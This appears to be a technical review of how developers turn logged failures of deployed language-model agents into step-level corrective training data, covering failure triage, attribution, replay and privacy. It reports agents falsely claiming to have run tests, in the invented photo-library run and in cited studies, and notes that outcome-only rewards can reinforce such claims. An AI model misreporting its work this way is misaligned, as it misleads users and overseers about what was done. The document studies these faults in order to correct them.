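# Turning logged failures of deployed AI agents into step-level corrective training data

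## What a logged agent failure contains and why developers correct a single step

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use such agents to answer customer-service requests, repair software and run commands on a computer. The software around the model, called the harness, normally logs every step the agent takes. When an agent fails, developers can turn that log into training data. They find the step that went wrong, write or sample a better action for that point, and train the model on the replacement. The reasoning behind this comes largely from earlier research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied it to language-model agents.

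A step is one decision by the model, consisting of its reasoning and the message or tool call it produces. An observation is what the tool sends back. A trajectory, or run, is the ordered sequence of steps and observations on one task. The prefix of a step is everything the model could see just before taking it. In *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents that type commands into a terminal, the prefix consists of the instruction, the earlier steps and their outputs.

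The action at step t is a_t, and the prefix after t steps is h_t. So h_0 is the task as the agent first receives it, and the agent has seen h_2 when it takes action a_3. (Many papers shift the index by one and write h_t for what the model sees before a_t.) The policy π is the model treated as a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | h) is the probability of action a given prefix h. Training on a failure changes that probability for some action after some prefix, and much of the difficulty is in choosing the action and the prefix.

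A production log holds more than this and is harder to use. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery at the Chinese company Meituan. The log records the agent's conversations in separate streams for the requests to the model, the agent's outputs and tool calls, the saved state, and what the customer saw. Another model later adds a diagnosis to each confirmed failure. To recover the prefix, the developers take the exact request the model received at the step being corrected, with its message history, tool definitions, business procedures and generation settings. They class everything else as hindsight, including the erroneous output, the rest of the conversation and the diagnosis, because the model did not have it when it erred. If hindsight leaks into the training target, the model learns to assert information that was not available at that step.

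### The photo-library run

Tian and colleagues illustrate their setting with a small task. A folder called `photos/` holds 412 pictures and another, `backup/`, holds 389. The agent must find every picture in `backup/` that is byte-identical to one in `photos/`, move it into an empty folder, `dupes/`, and list it in `report.csv`. Two tests check that `dupes/` contains exactly the true duplicates and that the report lists every moved file. The failed run of this task described below, including its figures, is an invented example.

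| Step | What the agent does | Observation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the three folders | 412 pictures, 389 pictures, none | Sound |
| 2 | Prints some file names from each folder | Both contain names such as `IMG_0231.jpg` | Sound |
| 3 | Decides that pictures with the same name are duplicates and writes the shared names to a list | 140 names | Wrong: the instruction asks for identical content |
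| 4 | Checks that it can write to `dupes/` | It can | Sound |
| 5 | Creates `report.csv` with a header row | No error | Sound |
| 6 | Moves the 140 listed files out of `backup/` | No error | Wrong files |
| 7 | Adds a row to the report for each moved file | 140 rows | Accurate record of a bad move |
| 8 | Submits, and reports that its checks passed | The run ends | False: it ran no checks |

Cameras reuse file numbers, so two different pictures can share a name. The search also misses a renamed copy of the same picture. The second test passes and the first fails, and the run scores 0. At step 3, knowing only h_2, the agent could have computed a checksum for each file (a short code derived from its bytes that is the same for identical files) and compared the checksums.

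Step 6 only carries out the plan from step 3. Step 8 is a separate fault, which an agent could also commit after doing the job properly. This fault is also realistic. Tian and colleagues catalogued the wrong steps that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, took on 2,017 terminal tasks, and false claims about tests were the most frequent kind.

### What a label on the whole run teaches

The easiest way to train on the photo-library run is to apply its score to everything the agent did. In common forms of reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts a task several times and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose 4 attempts in 16 pass. The average reward is 0.25, and in the simplest version every step of a failed attempt receives a weight of −0.25. The algorithm then penalizes listing the folders at step 1 as much as matching by file name at step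 3. With enough attempts, the penalty on listing the folders partly cancels, because successful attempts also begin with that step and give it a positive weight. Deployment logs rarely contain repeated attempts, and this one has a single run because the user asked only once.

Rewarding only test results can also reinforce bad steps. If an agent gets the answer right at the first try and then falsely claims to have verified it, it still passes the tests, and the reward strengthens the false claim. Tian and colleagues looked for this effect in TMax-4B, which another group had trained from the same base model on test results alone. They started it from prefixes where the base model had misbehaved and had a language model judge what it did next. False claims about tests fell only from 26.7% of samples to 22.5%, while printing a binary file as text, a rarer fault, rose from 4.1% to 21.9%. They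 used just 20 prefixes for each kind of misbehaviour, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a fivefold rise is hard to attribute to noise alone.

Outcome-based supervision means judging the final result, while process-based supervision means judging the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school maths problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct and everything from it onward as incorrect. Under this rule, steps 1 and 2 of the photo-library run would count as correct and steps 3 to 8 as incorrect, even the harmless ones.

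Both kinds of supervision produced similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% for a model that learned from final answers and 22.3% for one that imitated human solutions. They differed more in how often a correct answer rested on faulty reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% from the best purely outcome-based model contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8% from the best process-based method. The raters disagreed a good deal, and the 12.4% figure could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8% depending on how their disagreements are counted.

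They also trained reward models, which score solutions. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels. Outcome labels can therefore carry information about steps, at least on this dataset and with 96 sampled solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues studied process-based feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which Tian and colleagues cite for reward models that score each intermediate step.

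Scoring every step is laborious and may be unnecessary for agents. The most direct evidence comes from *PivotOPD* (2026), which tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores where a program called the oracle can work out the best remaining course of action. Across three models, 59% of failed runs contained a pivotal mistake, meaning an action that lengthened the best remaining route or made the task unsolvable. The first one came early, at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30. *PivotOPD* replayed 72 such runs by the model Qwen3-8B, replacing the first pivotal action with the oracle's. Success rose from 8% to 59%, while replacing a later pivotal action helped far less. Real deployments have no oracle, and in the other 41% of failed runs the oracle found no pivotal action to replace.

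Training results also support correcting single steps. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched an agent's failed runs for steps where a different action led to success when the agent itself finished the task. They trained only on those steps, 16% of the total. The trained agent scored 49.5% on 103 questions that require searching and tool use, a relative gain of 37% over its starting score. Their method beat every other training method they tried by at least five points, including one that used the same judge to score every step. A stronger model wrote the replacement actions, so choosing the right steps can explain only part of the gain over the starting score.

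### Why the agent's own failures are valuable

Instead of correcting failures, many developers train on good runs by a stronger model or a person. They use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target texts. But good runs don't include the situations that an agent's mistakes create. An expert at the photo task compares checksums at step 3, so no expert run ever contains a `dupes/` folder full of the wrong pictures. A model trained only on such runs has no example to follow after it makes that mistake, so a second mistake becomes more likely. This mismatch between training and deployment is called covariate shift.

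Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad it can get. Let a run last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured on states from the expert's runs. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

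The learner has T chances to make a first slip, each with a probability of about ε. After a slip it is in an unfamiliar situation and may, at worst, go wrong at every remaining step, up to T of them. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra loss can reach 25, half the maximum for the run. The bound is tight because on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

Now measure ε on the states that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

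J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

This follows from comparing a series of runs. The expert takes every step in the first run, the learner takes the first step in the second run, the first two in the third, and so on until the learner takes every step. Each run therefore hands one more step to the learner. On average, the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's with probability ε, and a different action raises the run's total cost by at most u. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u equal to 2, the 50-step run now has an extra cost of at most 1.

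Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is designed to achieve low error on the states the learner itself reaches. It first trains a policy on expert runs. The current policy then does the task, the expert labels each state the policy reached with the action it would have taken there, and the developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains. The cycle repeats, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert may also take over some of the steps, because a poor policy reaches states that a better one would never visit. On the photo-library run, the expert would write an action for every prefix from h_0 to h_7. At h_6, the wrong files are already in `dupes/`, so the right action is to move them back.

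For DAgger, the bound is J(expert) + uTε_N plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the states from all N rounds, and N has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes an expert who can label any state, unlimited runs in each round, and a bounded training loss that penalises every departure from the expert and is strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere, with a single minimum). Neural networks do not satisfy that last condition, so the theorem offers guidance for language models but does not guarantee the bound. It also gives no advantage when u is of the order of T. Moving files keeps u small because the move can be reversed, but if the agent had deleted them at step 6, no expert could have rescued the run.

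The drift does appear in language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) mapped agents' runs into a numerical space and found that covariate shift worsened as a run went on. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang et al., 2026) applied a version of DAgger to agents that fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 23.4% after SFT on expert runs alone. The 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9%.

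They also measured how far the smaller agent's action probabilities were from the expert's in states the agent had reached by itself, on a scale where 0 means identical. Under SFT the distance fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. One would expect the rebound under SFT from the compounding-error argument, but it is small and based on a sample of 100 tasks.

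These results support training in the agent's own states, but they do not show that correcting one step per run is enough, since the expert labelled every turn. Jiang and colleagues instead discard everything after the first error, arguing that a corrected policy would never reach those later states, so correcting them has no clear meaning. That seems right only to the extent that retraining prevents the error. An agent that still matches by file name one time in ten will need to know how to undo the move. *PivotOPD* trains agents both to avoid pivotal mistakes and to recover from them.

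### From the log to a retrained model

Correction keeps the user's goal and the prefix h_2, and changes a_3. Relabelling, the approach in *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), instead keeps the failed run unchanged and replaces its goal with one that the run did achieve. The photo-library run would become a demonstration of how to move pictures whose names match. That may be a good example of moving files, but it doesn't show how to find identical pictures, which is what the user wanted.

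The operations usually come in the order below. Jiang and colleagues skip the second because they train on the single decision and do not continue the conversation. Tian and colleagues find errors while the agent is still working and have a stronger model repair each one, so that the run can continue and later errors can appear.

1. Select the failure. The developer confirms that the run failed and that the model was at fault; a broken tool or a badly written instruction needs repair, and retraining the model to work around it would be a mistake.
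2. Restore the environment, if the agent has to act again from the middle of the run. For h_2 that means both picture folders intact and `dupes/` empty.
3. Locate the failed step. A rule that picks the earliest wrong decision selects step 3.
4. Produce a corrected action for the same prefix, such as comparing checksums, and check it.
5. Build the training example. It can consist of h_2 with the corrected action as the text to reproduce, or of h_2 with both actions and a mark on the better one.
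6. Retrain the model.
7. Test the new model on cases that played no part in training, to find out whether it still makes the error and whether it has become worse at anything else, before it replaces the old one.

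## Deciding which logged failures the model should be retrained on

The photo-library run scored 0 because `dupes/` held the wrong pictures, but the developers can't tell from the score alone what to repair. If the instruction had asked for "pictures that are in both folders" without mentioning identical content, matching by name would have been a fair reading, and the developers should rewrite the instruction. The score would also be 0 if a fault in the harness had blocked the agent's attempt to compute checksums, or if the agent had moved the right pictures and the test had checked them against an outdated list. In each of these cases, retraining the model would leave the real fault in place. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides faulty test tasks into problems of instruction, environment and evaluation. One of its examples is a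 prompt that tells the agent to inspect a project's git history on a machine without git.

Benchmarks wrongly score runs as failures often enough to matter. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was impossible, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. With a sample of this size, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The share also varied widely between benchmarks. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, which checks database records, but 5 among 23 in WebArena. They sampled only failures, so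 they could not estimate how many unsuccessful runs were scored as passes.

A deployed agent usually has no program that checks its work. Developers instead have complaints, ratings and signs such as a customer repeatedly asking for a human, which are weaker evidence than a test. For example, a customer may leave a one-star rating because the agent correctly refused a refund.

### How Meituan inspects its agent's conversations

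Jiang and colleagues continuously inspect their customer-service agent's conversations. An external frontier model does the screening, analysis and review, so the deployed model never evaluates its own work.

Each inspection starts by freezing its input, meaning the list of conversations and the evidence the judges will see. The evidence comprises the dialogue, the tool calls and results, the state of the order and the business rules that applied. The developers keep other information for auditing, such as earlier quality scores, the version of the model that replied and any experiment the conversation belonged to, but they leave it out of every judge's prompt. Write ξ for the evidence on a case and μ for this other information. A judge h must then satisfy

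h(ξ, μ) = h(ξ, μ′)

for every μ and μ′, so that changing the labels cannot change the verdict. A judge that knew an earlier check had failed the conversation could simply repeat that result.

A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also records whether a defect is visible, how many places in the log support it, how likely the case is to survive later review, and how far the verdict depends on evidence missing from the log. A conversation becomes a high-confidence suspect only if the defect is visible and the other three measures meet set thresholds. A low rating or a long conversation can raise the score but cannot qualify a case on its own. If the screening crashes, the case does not advance, because a crash is not evidence that the agent failed.

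Full analysis is resource-intensive, so the system fills a limited quota with the highest-scoring cases, cases that score close to the screening threshold, and an exploratory sample of low-scoring or rare cases. For each one, an analyst model records what the customer wanted, which procedure the system selected, what the agent did or promised, whether that broke a rule, and whether the evidence is sufficient. Each conclusion must cite a specific place in the evidence. A separate reviewer then challenges the record, and records with conflicts or gaps go back for correction. A case then counts as a failure only if it has a single identifiable faulty turn and complete evidence.

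Each case ends in one of four states, and only the first can lead to training:

- Bad: the reviewer confirmed a failure and the case passed the gate.
- Expected: the agent behaved as the rules required.
- Inconclusive: the available evidence does not settle the matter.
- Fail: the review or the infrastructure broke down, so there is no verdict on the agent.

In one inspected conversation from Saudi Arabia, the agent followed the rules, although its behaviour looked wrong at first. The customer wanted a refund for an order they had cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never gave a refund status, and it displayed an order from a different merchant. But the customer had not yet selected an order, and the tool that identifies orders had returned nothing, so the rules allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick one. The displayed order was the picker's suggestion, awaiting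 confirmation. The first review rejected the analysis. After corrections, a second review classed the conversation as expected behaviour. The inspection took 26 minutes.

### Why the highest-scoring suspects are not enough

Confirmed failures become positive examples for the screener, and conversations with an "expected" verdict become negative examples. Inconclusive and broken-down cases are not used as either. This feedback can reinforce the screener's biases. Suppose the screener gives high scores to rude replies and low scores to polite replies about the wrong order. If analysts see only the top-scoring conversations, they confirm many rude replies as failures, and the screener receives more examples of rudeness. Nobody examines the polite replies, so no label corrects their low scores. The training set fills with rude replies, and a later fall in confirmed failures may only mean that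 the agent has become more polite.

The borderline group shows how reliable the screener is where it is least certain. Only the exploratory group can bring in kinds of failure that the screener scores low, and if it is sampled at random, it also gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose 9,000 conversations score low, and analysts examine 90 of them at random and find 3 failures. That suggests about 300 failures among the 9,000, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 840. Examining only random cases would waste most of the quota on sound conversations. Jiang and colleagues argue for mixing the groups, but their ablation experiments compare training methods and don't test the sampling rule.

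Their headline failure rate divides confirmed failures by all the conversations in the window, including those that nobody analysed in depth. If every confirmed failure is real, this is a lower bound on the true rate. The measured rate can rise because the agent fails more often or because the screener catches more of its failures.

Some of the bias enters before screening. In an early snapshot of Meituan's logs, one scenario accounted for 37.8% of conversations, so a sample drawn in proportion to traffic would contain few examples of rarer scenarios. Failures that raise an error message are also easier to find. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents respond to tool faults, cites earlier findings that agents catch silent errors less often than explicit ones, and whoever searches the logs probably does too. Every command in the photo-library run succeeded, so a filter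 that looks for error messages would have missed it.

### Finding the component at fault

Even a confirmed failure may not be the model's fault. In another Saudi conversation, a customer complained about an order from Merchant A, and the agent looked up an old order from Merchant B. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the Merchant B order again. The reviewer confirmed this as a failure, but the tool that identifies orders had returned the Merchant B order each time, so the model, the tool or both could be responsible.

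The next stage is finding the cause of the failure, which Jiang and colleagues call attribution. Each possible cause has its own remedy. Attribution draws on the complete run, the instructions and tool definitions the model received, recent changes to them, how well earlier training covered similar situations, and the version of the judge.

| Cause | Evidence sought | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The tools work, the context is the same, and the wrong decision recurs | Build a training example |
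| Written procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise the text |
| Tool, harness or router | A mismatch in a tool's definition, in how the harness passes calls and results, or in where it sends the request | Repair the software |
| Judge or inspection | The evidence does not support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and assign no quality label |

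A fault that appears just after someone edits a procedure may have nothing to do with the edit. Where feasible, the system therefore replays the case and varies one component at a time: the model, the written instructions, or the tools and harness. For example, developers could restart the agent from h_2 twenty times with the vague photo-library instruction and find that it matches by name in 14 runs. If it does so in only 1 of twenty runs after they clarify the instruction and change nothing else, the instruction is the likely cause. If the count stayed near 14 with the clearer wording and also with a repaired harness, they would suspect the model. Each test needs repeated runs because the agent samples its actions, so the result of a single replay could be due to chance.

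Swapping the model is the hardest of these tests to interpret. A stronger model may succeed by guessing what the user meant by a vague instruction, so its success doesn't show that the instruction was adequate. When replay cannot isolate the cause, the case is labeled as having several causes or an unknown one. If the earliest fault belongs to a tool, the case goes to repair even when the model also erred later, because the later decisions rested on corrupted information. The conversation about Merchant B might well fall under that rule. Replay and the "unknown" label limit mistakes in attribution, but those that remain pass into the training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attribution relies on a model's judgment and do not report how often that judgment is right.

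*Co-Harness* (2026) has a language model read the failed run and the harness configuration, then name one root cause. The options are an ambiguous prompt, a faulty tool definition, a missing skill, a mismatch in the software between model and tools, overflowing memory, and an error by the agent. The model must cite an event from the run and propose a change to the configuration. This takes much less compute than replay, but the prompt has no option for a faulty judge or an unknown cause, so the model gives even doubtful cases a definite label.

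### Learning to work around a broken tool

If the developers blame the model for the harness fault that blocks checksums, a reviewer might write a correction for step 3 that compares file sizes, since that command works. Training then raises the probability of comparing sizes after h_2. But h_2 contains no sign that checksums are unavailable, because the agent has not tried one yet. The model can therefore only learn to prefer file sizes in situations of this kind, and it will keep doing so after the engineers fix the harness. The workaround also introduces errors, because different pictures can have the same size.

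Evaluation can reward the same habit. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the documentation of benchmark tools with what the tools do. In tau2-bench's customer-service tasks for a telephone company, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its documentation says the line must be active, but the code that should check this is disabled, so the tool will add 40 GB to a suspended line and bill the customer $80. In all 1,120 runs they constructed to reach this defect, the benchmark's evaluator rewarded adding data to a suspended line. After they repaired the tool, it failed the runs. Training against the original evaluator would therefore reward an agent for adding data to suspended lines. They didn't train an agent this way, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions reaches the defect, so the effect on real training remains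 an inference.

Random faults seem to do less harm at low rates. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools failed at random during reinforcement learning, returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The trained agents then worked in an environment without faults. They coped with mild failure rates in training but did clearly worse on all measures when the rate reached 10%. The experiment did not cover tools that always break in the same way, which, unlike random outages, give the model something consistent to adapt to.

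### Clustering failures and probing the live model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects failures in bulk. A large language model maintains smaller deployed models that perform single-turn tasks such as sorting customer requests, so there are no long runs to analyze. Each logged record holds the input, the small model's output, a corrected output, a pass or fail verdict and the reason for it. The verdict comes from a scoring program or a judge model, and a person can override it. The system mostly accepts these verdicts, whereas at Meituan most of the inspection is done to establish them.

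It groups the failures into clusters and marks each cluster as fixable by training or as having an external cause, such as a badly designed prompt, a mismatched output format or ambiguous inputs. In one test, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The model put 39 of its 40 misclassified questions about flight status into a general category for time, along with 23 of its 26 misclassified questions about how long a replacement bank card takes. The system traced these errors to wording, since questions of both kinds begin with "how long".

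Before building training data, the system tests the live model on new inputs to confirm that the weakness is systematic. If the model confuses two categories, the system writes requests close to the boundary between them. If long inputs cause errors, the system lengthens short inputs that the model used to handle correctly until it fails. Inputs that trigger the error can go straight into the training set. For the photo-library agent, a test input might be a new pair of folders in which different pictures share names.

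Probing changes the input and keeps the system fixed. It can show that an error recurs but not which component causes it, because a badly worded prompt also causes recurring errors. Controlled replay changes one component and keeps the input fixed, which helps locate the cause of a single failure but doesn't show how common the problem is. Developers who can do both should probe first, then replay a few cases from each cluster that proves systematic.

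The clusters also have to be narrow enough to act on. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared two ways of grouping 961 agent failures. With eight fixed categories, 264 failures fell under "incomplete". Grouping by a description of the specific error split those 264 across 163 groups, and the largest group in the whole set had 11 members. In one group, agents handed a customer to a human and skipped the required closing actions. In another, agents kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the file. Correcting one of these errors would do little to fix the other.

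Some records contain a faulty question or label, so training on them would teach the model the wrong thing however it had responded. Atreja and colleagues tested their system on synthetic logs that included a maths problem in which "bought" had become "didn't buy" while the answer still assumed a purchase. Retraining on such logs without filtering cut accuracy on one set of problems from 71.6% to 62.6% in the first noisy round, although this unfiltered baseline also trained on some of the model's own uncorrected mistakes. Triage doesn't catch every faulty record. In the request-sorting test, someone had labelled a question about today's weather as a query about a replacement bank card, and the system identified the error only among the failures that remained after retraining.

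### Personal data in production logs

A genuine failure that was the model's fault can still be unsuitable for training because of what the conversation contains. Jiang and colleagues require explicit authorisation to collect production conversations, removal of identifying details, access only for those who need it, and a record of that access. They also bar credentials and customer identifiers from prompts and reports. Removing these details conflicts with the need to preserve the prefix exactly. Replacing a detail such as a name with a consistent placeholder will usually leave the model's decision unchanged, but not if the error concerned that detail, as when an agent sends a delivery to the wrong address.

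A model retrained on logged failures may memorise personal details from the logs and repeat them to someone else. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially prone to leak from current models. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tried to extract such details from fine-tuned models and compared four defences. One was differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. It greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. Methods applied after training, as a group, gave a more consistent balance between privacy and performance. Developers can run extraction tests without endangering anyone by using data about invented people, as *Reconstruction of Personally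 Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) does.

The choice of training target also affects which personal details the model learns to reproduce. When Jiang and colleagues trained their first version on past conversations, the model learned to reproduce only the agent's messages and tool calls, with customer messages and tool results serving as context. A home address therefore becomes a target only when the agent repeats it. A delivery service's agent will sometimes do this, so developers need to check both the prefix and the corrected action for personal details.

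The law may also require developers to delete a logged conversation later. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data (*Hubble*, 2025). A conversation is simple to delete from a log, but its influence on a model's weights isn't stored in one place that can be deleted. Jiang and colleagues link every training example to its source case, so developers can at least find the examples that came from a deleted conversation. Whether the conversation still affects later models depends on how the developers retrain. Atreja and colleagues restart from the original base model each time, mainly so that they can trace failures to the current dataset, and a conversation they had removed from all their training data would have no effect on the next model. Jiang and colleagues continue from the previous version, so a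 deleted conversation can still influence later ones.

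## Resuming a logged run from an intermediate step

Once developers have chosen a failure that retraining should fix, they may want to see where a different action would have led. To try one at step 3 of the photo-library run, they have to restore both the text the model had seen and the machine it was working on to their state just after step 2.

*Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted reinforcement-learning runs, divides the machine's state at a given step into files and runtime state, such as running processes. A run can resume from a saved point only after the system has captured both and linked them to the log of what the model had seen by that step. *Belayer* makes no guarantee about changes that deployed agents make outside their own machine, such as to a customer's order or a bank balance.

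### Methods that need only the text

Restoring the text means recovering the exact request the model received, including its tool definitions and settings. The log entries may not be enough to rebuild it, because some harnesses shorten old tool outputs to save space. A file listing may appear in full in the request at step 5, but only its first lines may remain in the request at step 40.

Several training methods need only text. SFT trains on a corrected action, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on two actions for the same prefix, with one marked as better. PivotRL, which Tian and colleagues compare with their own method, samples several actions for one step of a recorded run. It rewards those that match the recorded action or that a judge considers equivalent to it, so it doesn't need to execute them.

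Developers also need the machine when they judge an action by what happens after it. In MiRL, for example, the agent continues from the step where it erred, and its reward depends partly on whether it completes the task. Developers also need the machine when they check a correction by letting the agent finish the run, or when they estimate the agent's chance of success from a given step.

### Re-running the recorded commands

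Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted failed runs on SWE-bench Verified from many intermediate steps. Their replay works as follows:

1. Start a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, from the task's saved image. It has no network access.
2. Run the recorded commands in their original order, each with its original time limit.
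3. After each command, compare the output and the state of the files with the record.
4. At the first mismatch, discard the run.
5. Save the container as a new image at the start, every 5 steps up to step 50, every 10 steps after that, and just before the last step.
6. To resume from a given step, load the nearest earlier image and replay any remaining commands under the same check. Then give the agent the recorded messages and let it continue with a new random seed and the steps left in its budget.

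The model generates nothing until the last stage, because regenerating its earlier steps could produce a different run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because rounding varies slightly with how many requests the provider processes together. *AgentRewind* (2026), which lets a working agent return to an earlier checkpoint, also takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log.

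Shen and colleagues also tested whether resuming changes the agent's chance of success. On five tasks, they compared eight continuations from the beginning (h_0) with ordinary runs and found no significant difference. This is a weak test. On one task, successes fell from 2 in 8 to none, which could be chance or a real drop. Also, a continuation from h_0 replays no commands, so the comparison provides little evidence about states restored from the middle of a run.

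### What counts as a match

Tian and colleagues keep a prefix only if every command returns exactly the recorded output. This rule is simple, but it also discards prefixes over harmless differences. Suppose the photo agent had listed its files with `ls -l` after creating `report.csv` at step 5. The listing includes the file's creation time, which would be later in the replay, so the rule would discard the prefix even though the agent's situation was the same.

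Shen and colleagues mask such values before comparing. They wrote 26 rules for timestamps, durations, temporary paths, memory addresses, labelled hashes and process numbers, and fixed them before the first agent run so that they could not loosen them later to rescue particular cases. They also accept a match when the same lines, or even the same characters, appear in a different order. This last allowance is permissive enough to match "140 files moved" with "104 files moved".

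A second check compares a fingerprint of the machine's state, made up of the list of changed files outside caches and logs, the command's exit code, and git's record of changes to the project. Step 6 of the photo-library run prints nothing when it succeeds, so comparing outputs would not show whether the replay moved the right pictures, but the list of changed files would. If a command silently writes a random key to a file outside the project, however, the fingerprint matches each time even though the file's contents differ. Of the 24 runs that failed to replay, only two first differed in the fingerprint, one in the exit code and one in the list of changed files. The other 22 first differed in their printed output.

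### How many runs survive replay

| | Tian and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What has to replay | The prefix of one wrong step | The whole run |
| Match rule | Identical output | Masked output, in any order, plus the fingerprint |
| Tasks | Varied terminal tasks | Software issues from SWE-bench Verified |
| Survived | 219 of 640 prefixes (34%) | 70 of 94 runs (74%) |

Shen and colleagues got a similar rate, 72%, with a second, weaker agent. But the gap between 34% and 74% doesn't measure the benefit of masking, because the two studies used different tasks and agents and differ in too many other ways. Tian and colleagues replayed prefixes, which are shorter than whole runs and should be easier to replay, so this difference favours them. Shen and colleagues cut off the network, which favours them, since Tian and colleagues name network conditions, along with time and randomness,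 as a reason outputs change.

Applying both rules to the same logs would show how much masking contributes. A breakdown by Shen and colleagues gives a hint. It lists 28 exact matches, 32 matches after sorting lines and 10 matches on characters alone, totaling the 70 surviving runs. If these figures show the loosest comparison each run needed, requiring the original order would have kept only 28 of 94 runs (30%), close to the rate in MiRL. That reading is uncertain because the breakdown is labeled as counting steps, and the accompanying text describes most matches as exact.

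Discarding whole runs also wastes usable prefixes. Among the runs that failed to replay, the median first mismatch was at step 17, so half of them matched the log for at least 16 steps. Shen and colleagues needed the complete run because they measured the chance of success throughout, but a developer who wants to correct step 3 needs only h_2 and can ignore a mismatch at step 17.

### How discarding runs biases the data

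If each command had an independent 2% chance of producing a different output, 82% of 10-step prefixes would survive but only 36% of 50-step prefixes, so late errors would be underrepresented in the training data. However, Shen and colleagues found that their longest runs, which had hit the 100-step limit, survived most often, at 18 of 20, compared with 12 of 20 for medium-length runs. They suggest that the longest runs rarely reached commands with variable output. Chance could explain much of the difference between such small groups, but run length by itself is clearly a poor guide to survival.

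The type of command probably matters more. Most first mismatches came when the agent ran a Python script, ran tests, set changes aside with `git stash` or wrote a file. Runs with a lot of testing may therefore drop out, along with the errors agents make when interpreting test results.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their check may bias the training data. They sampled 80 prefixes for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour, but later measured the effect of training for four kinds that had enough prefixes left. Killing processes without checking what they are was not one of the four, possibly because an agent that has just listed the running processes has process numbers in its prefix, and these usually change from run to run.

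Shen and colleagues replaced discarded runs with others of similar length that had ended in the same way. This preserves the mix of lengths but cannot recover errors that occur only after unrepeatable commands. Developers can still use the discarded prefixes to train on single decisions, since the text is intact. They should also count the remaining runs for each kind of error before training, because the agent is unlikely to improve much on errors that are nearly absent from the data.

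### Saving the state during the run

A snapshot saves the machine's state while the agent is working, so nobody has to reconstruct it later, and commands that can't be repeated aren't a problem. But the harness has to take snapshots before anyone knows whether the run will fail. Tian and colleagues chose not to save a snapshot at every step because of the storage it would require.

The agent also has to wait for each snapshot. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports 0.84 and 1.07 seconds per snapshot for two systems that save a whole virtual machine. A method that copied the files and re-ran earlier commands took 14.2 seconds to restore a state, about half of it on the commands. On these figures, taking a snapshot at every step would add about a minute to every user's 60-step run, whereas replay takes 14 seconds and is needed only for the runs that developers decide to examine. Replay would take longer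 if the original commands were slow.

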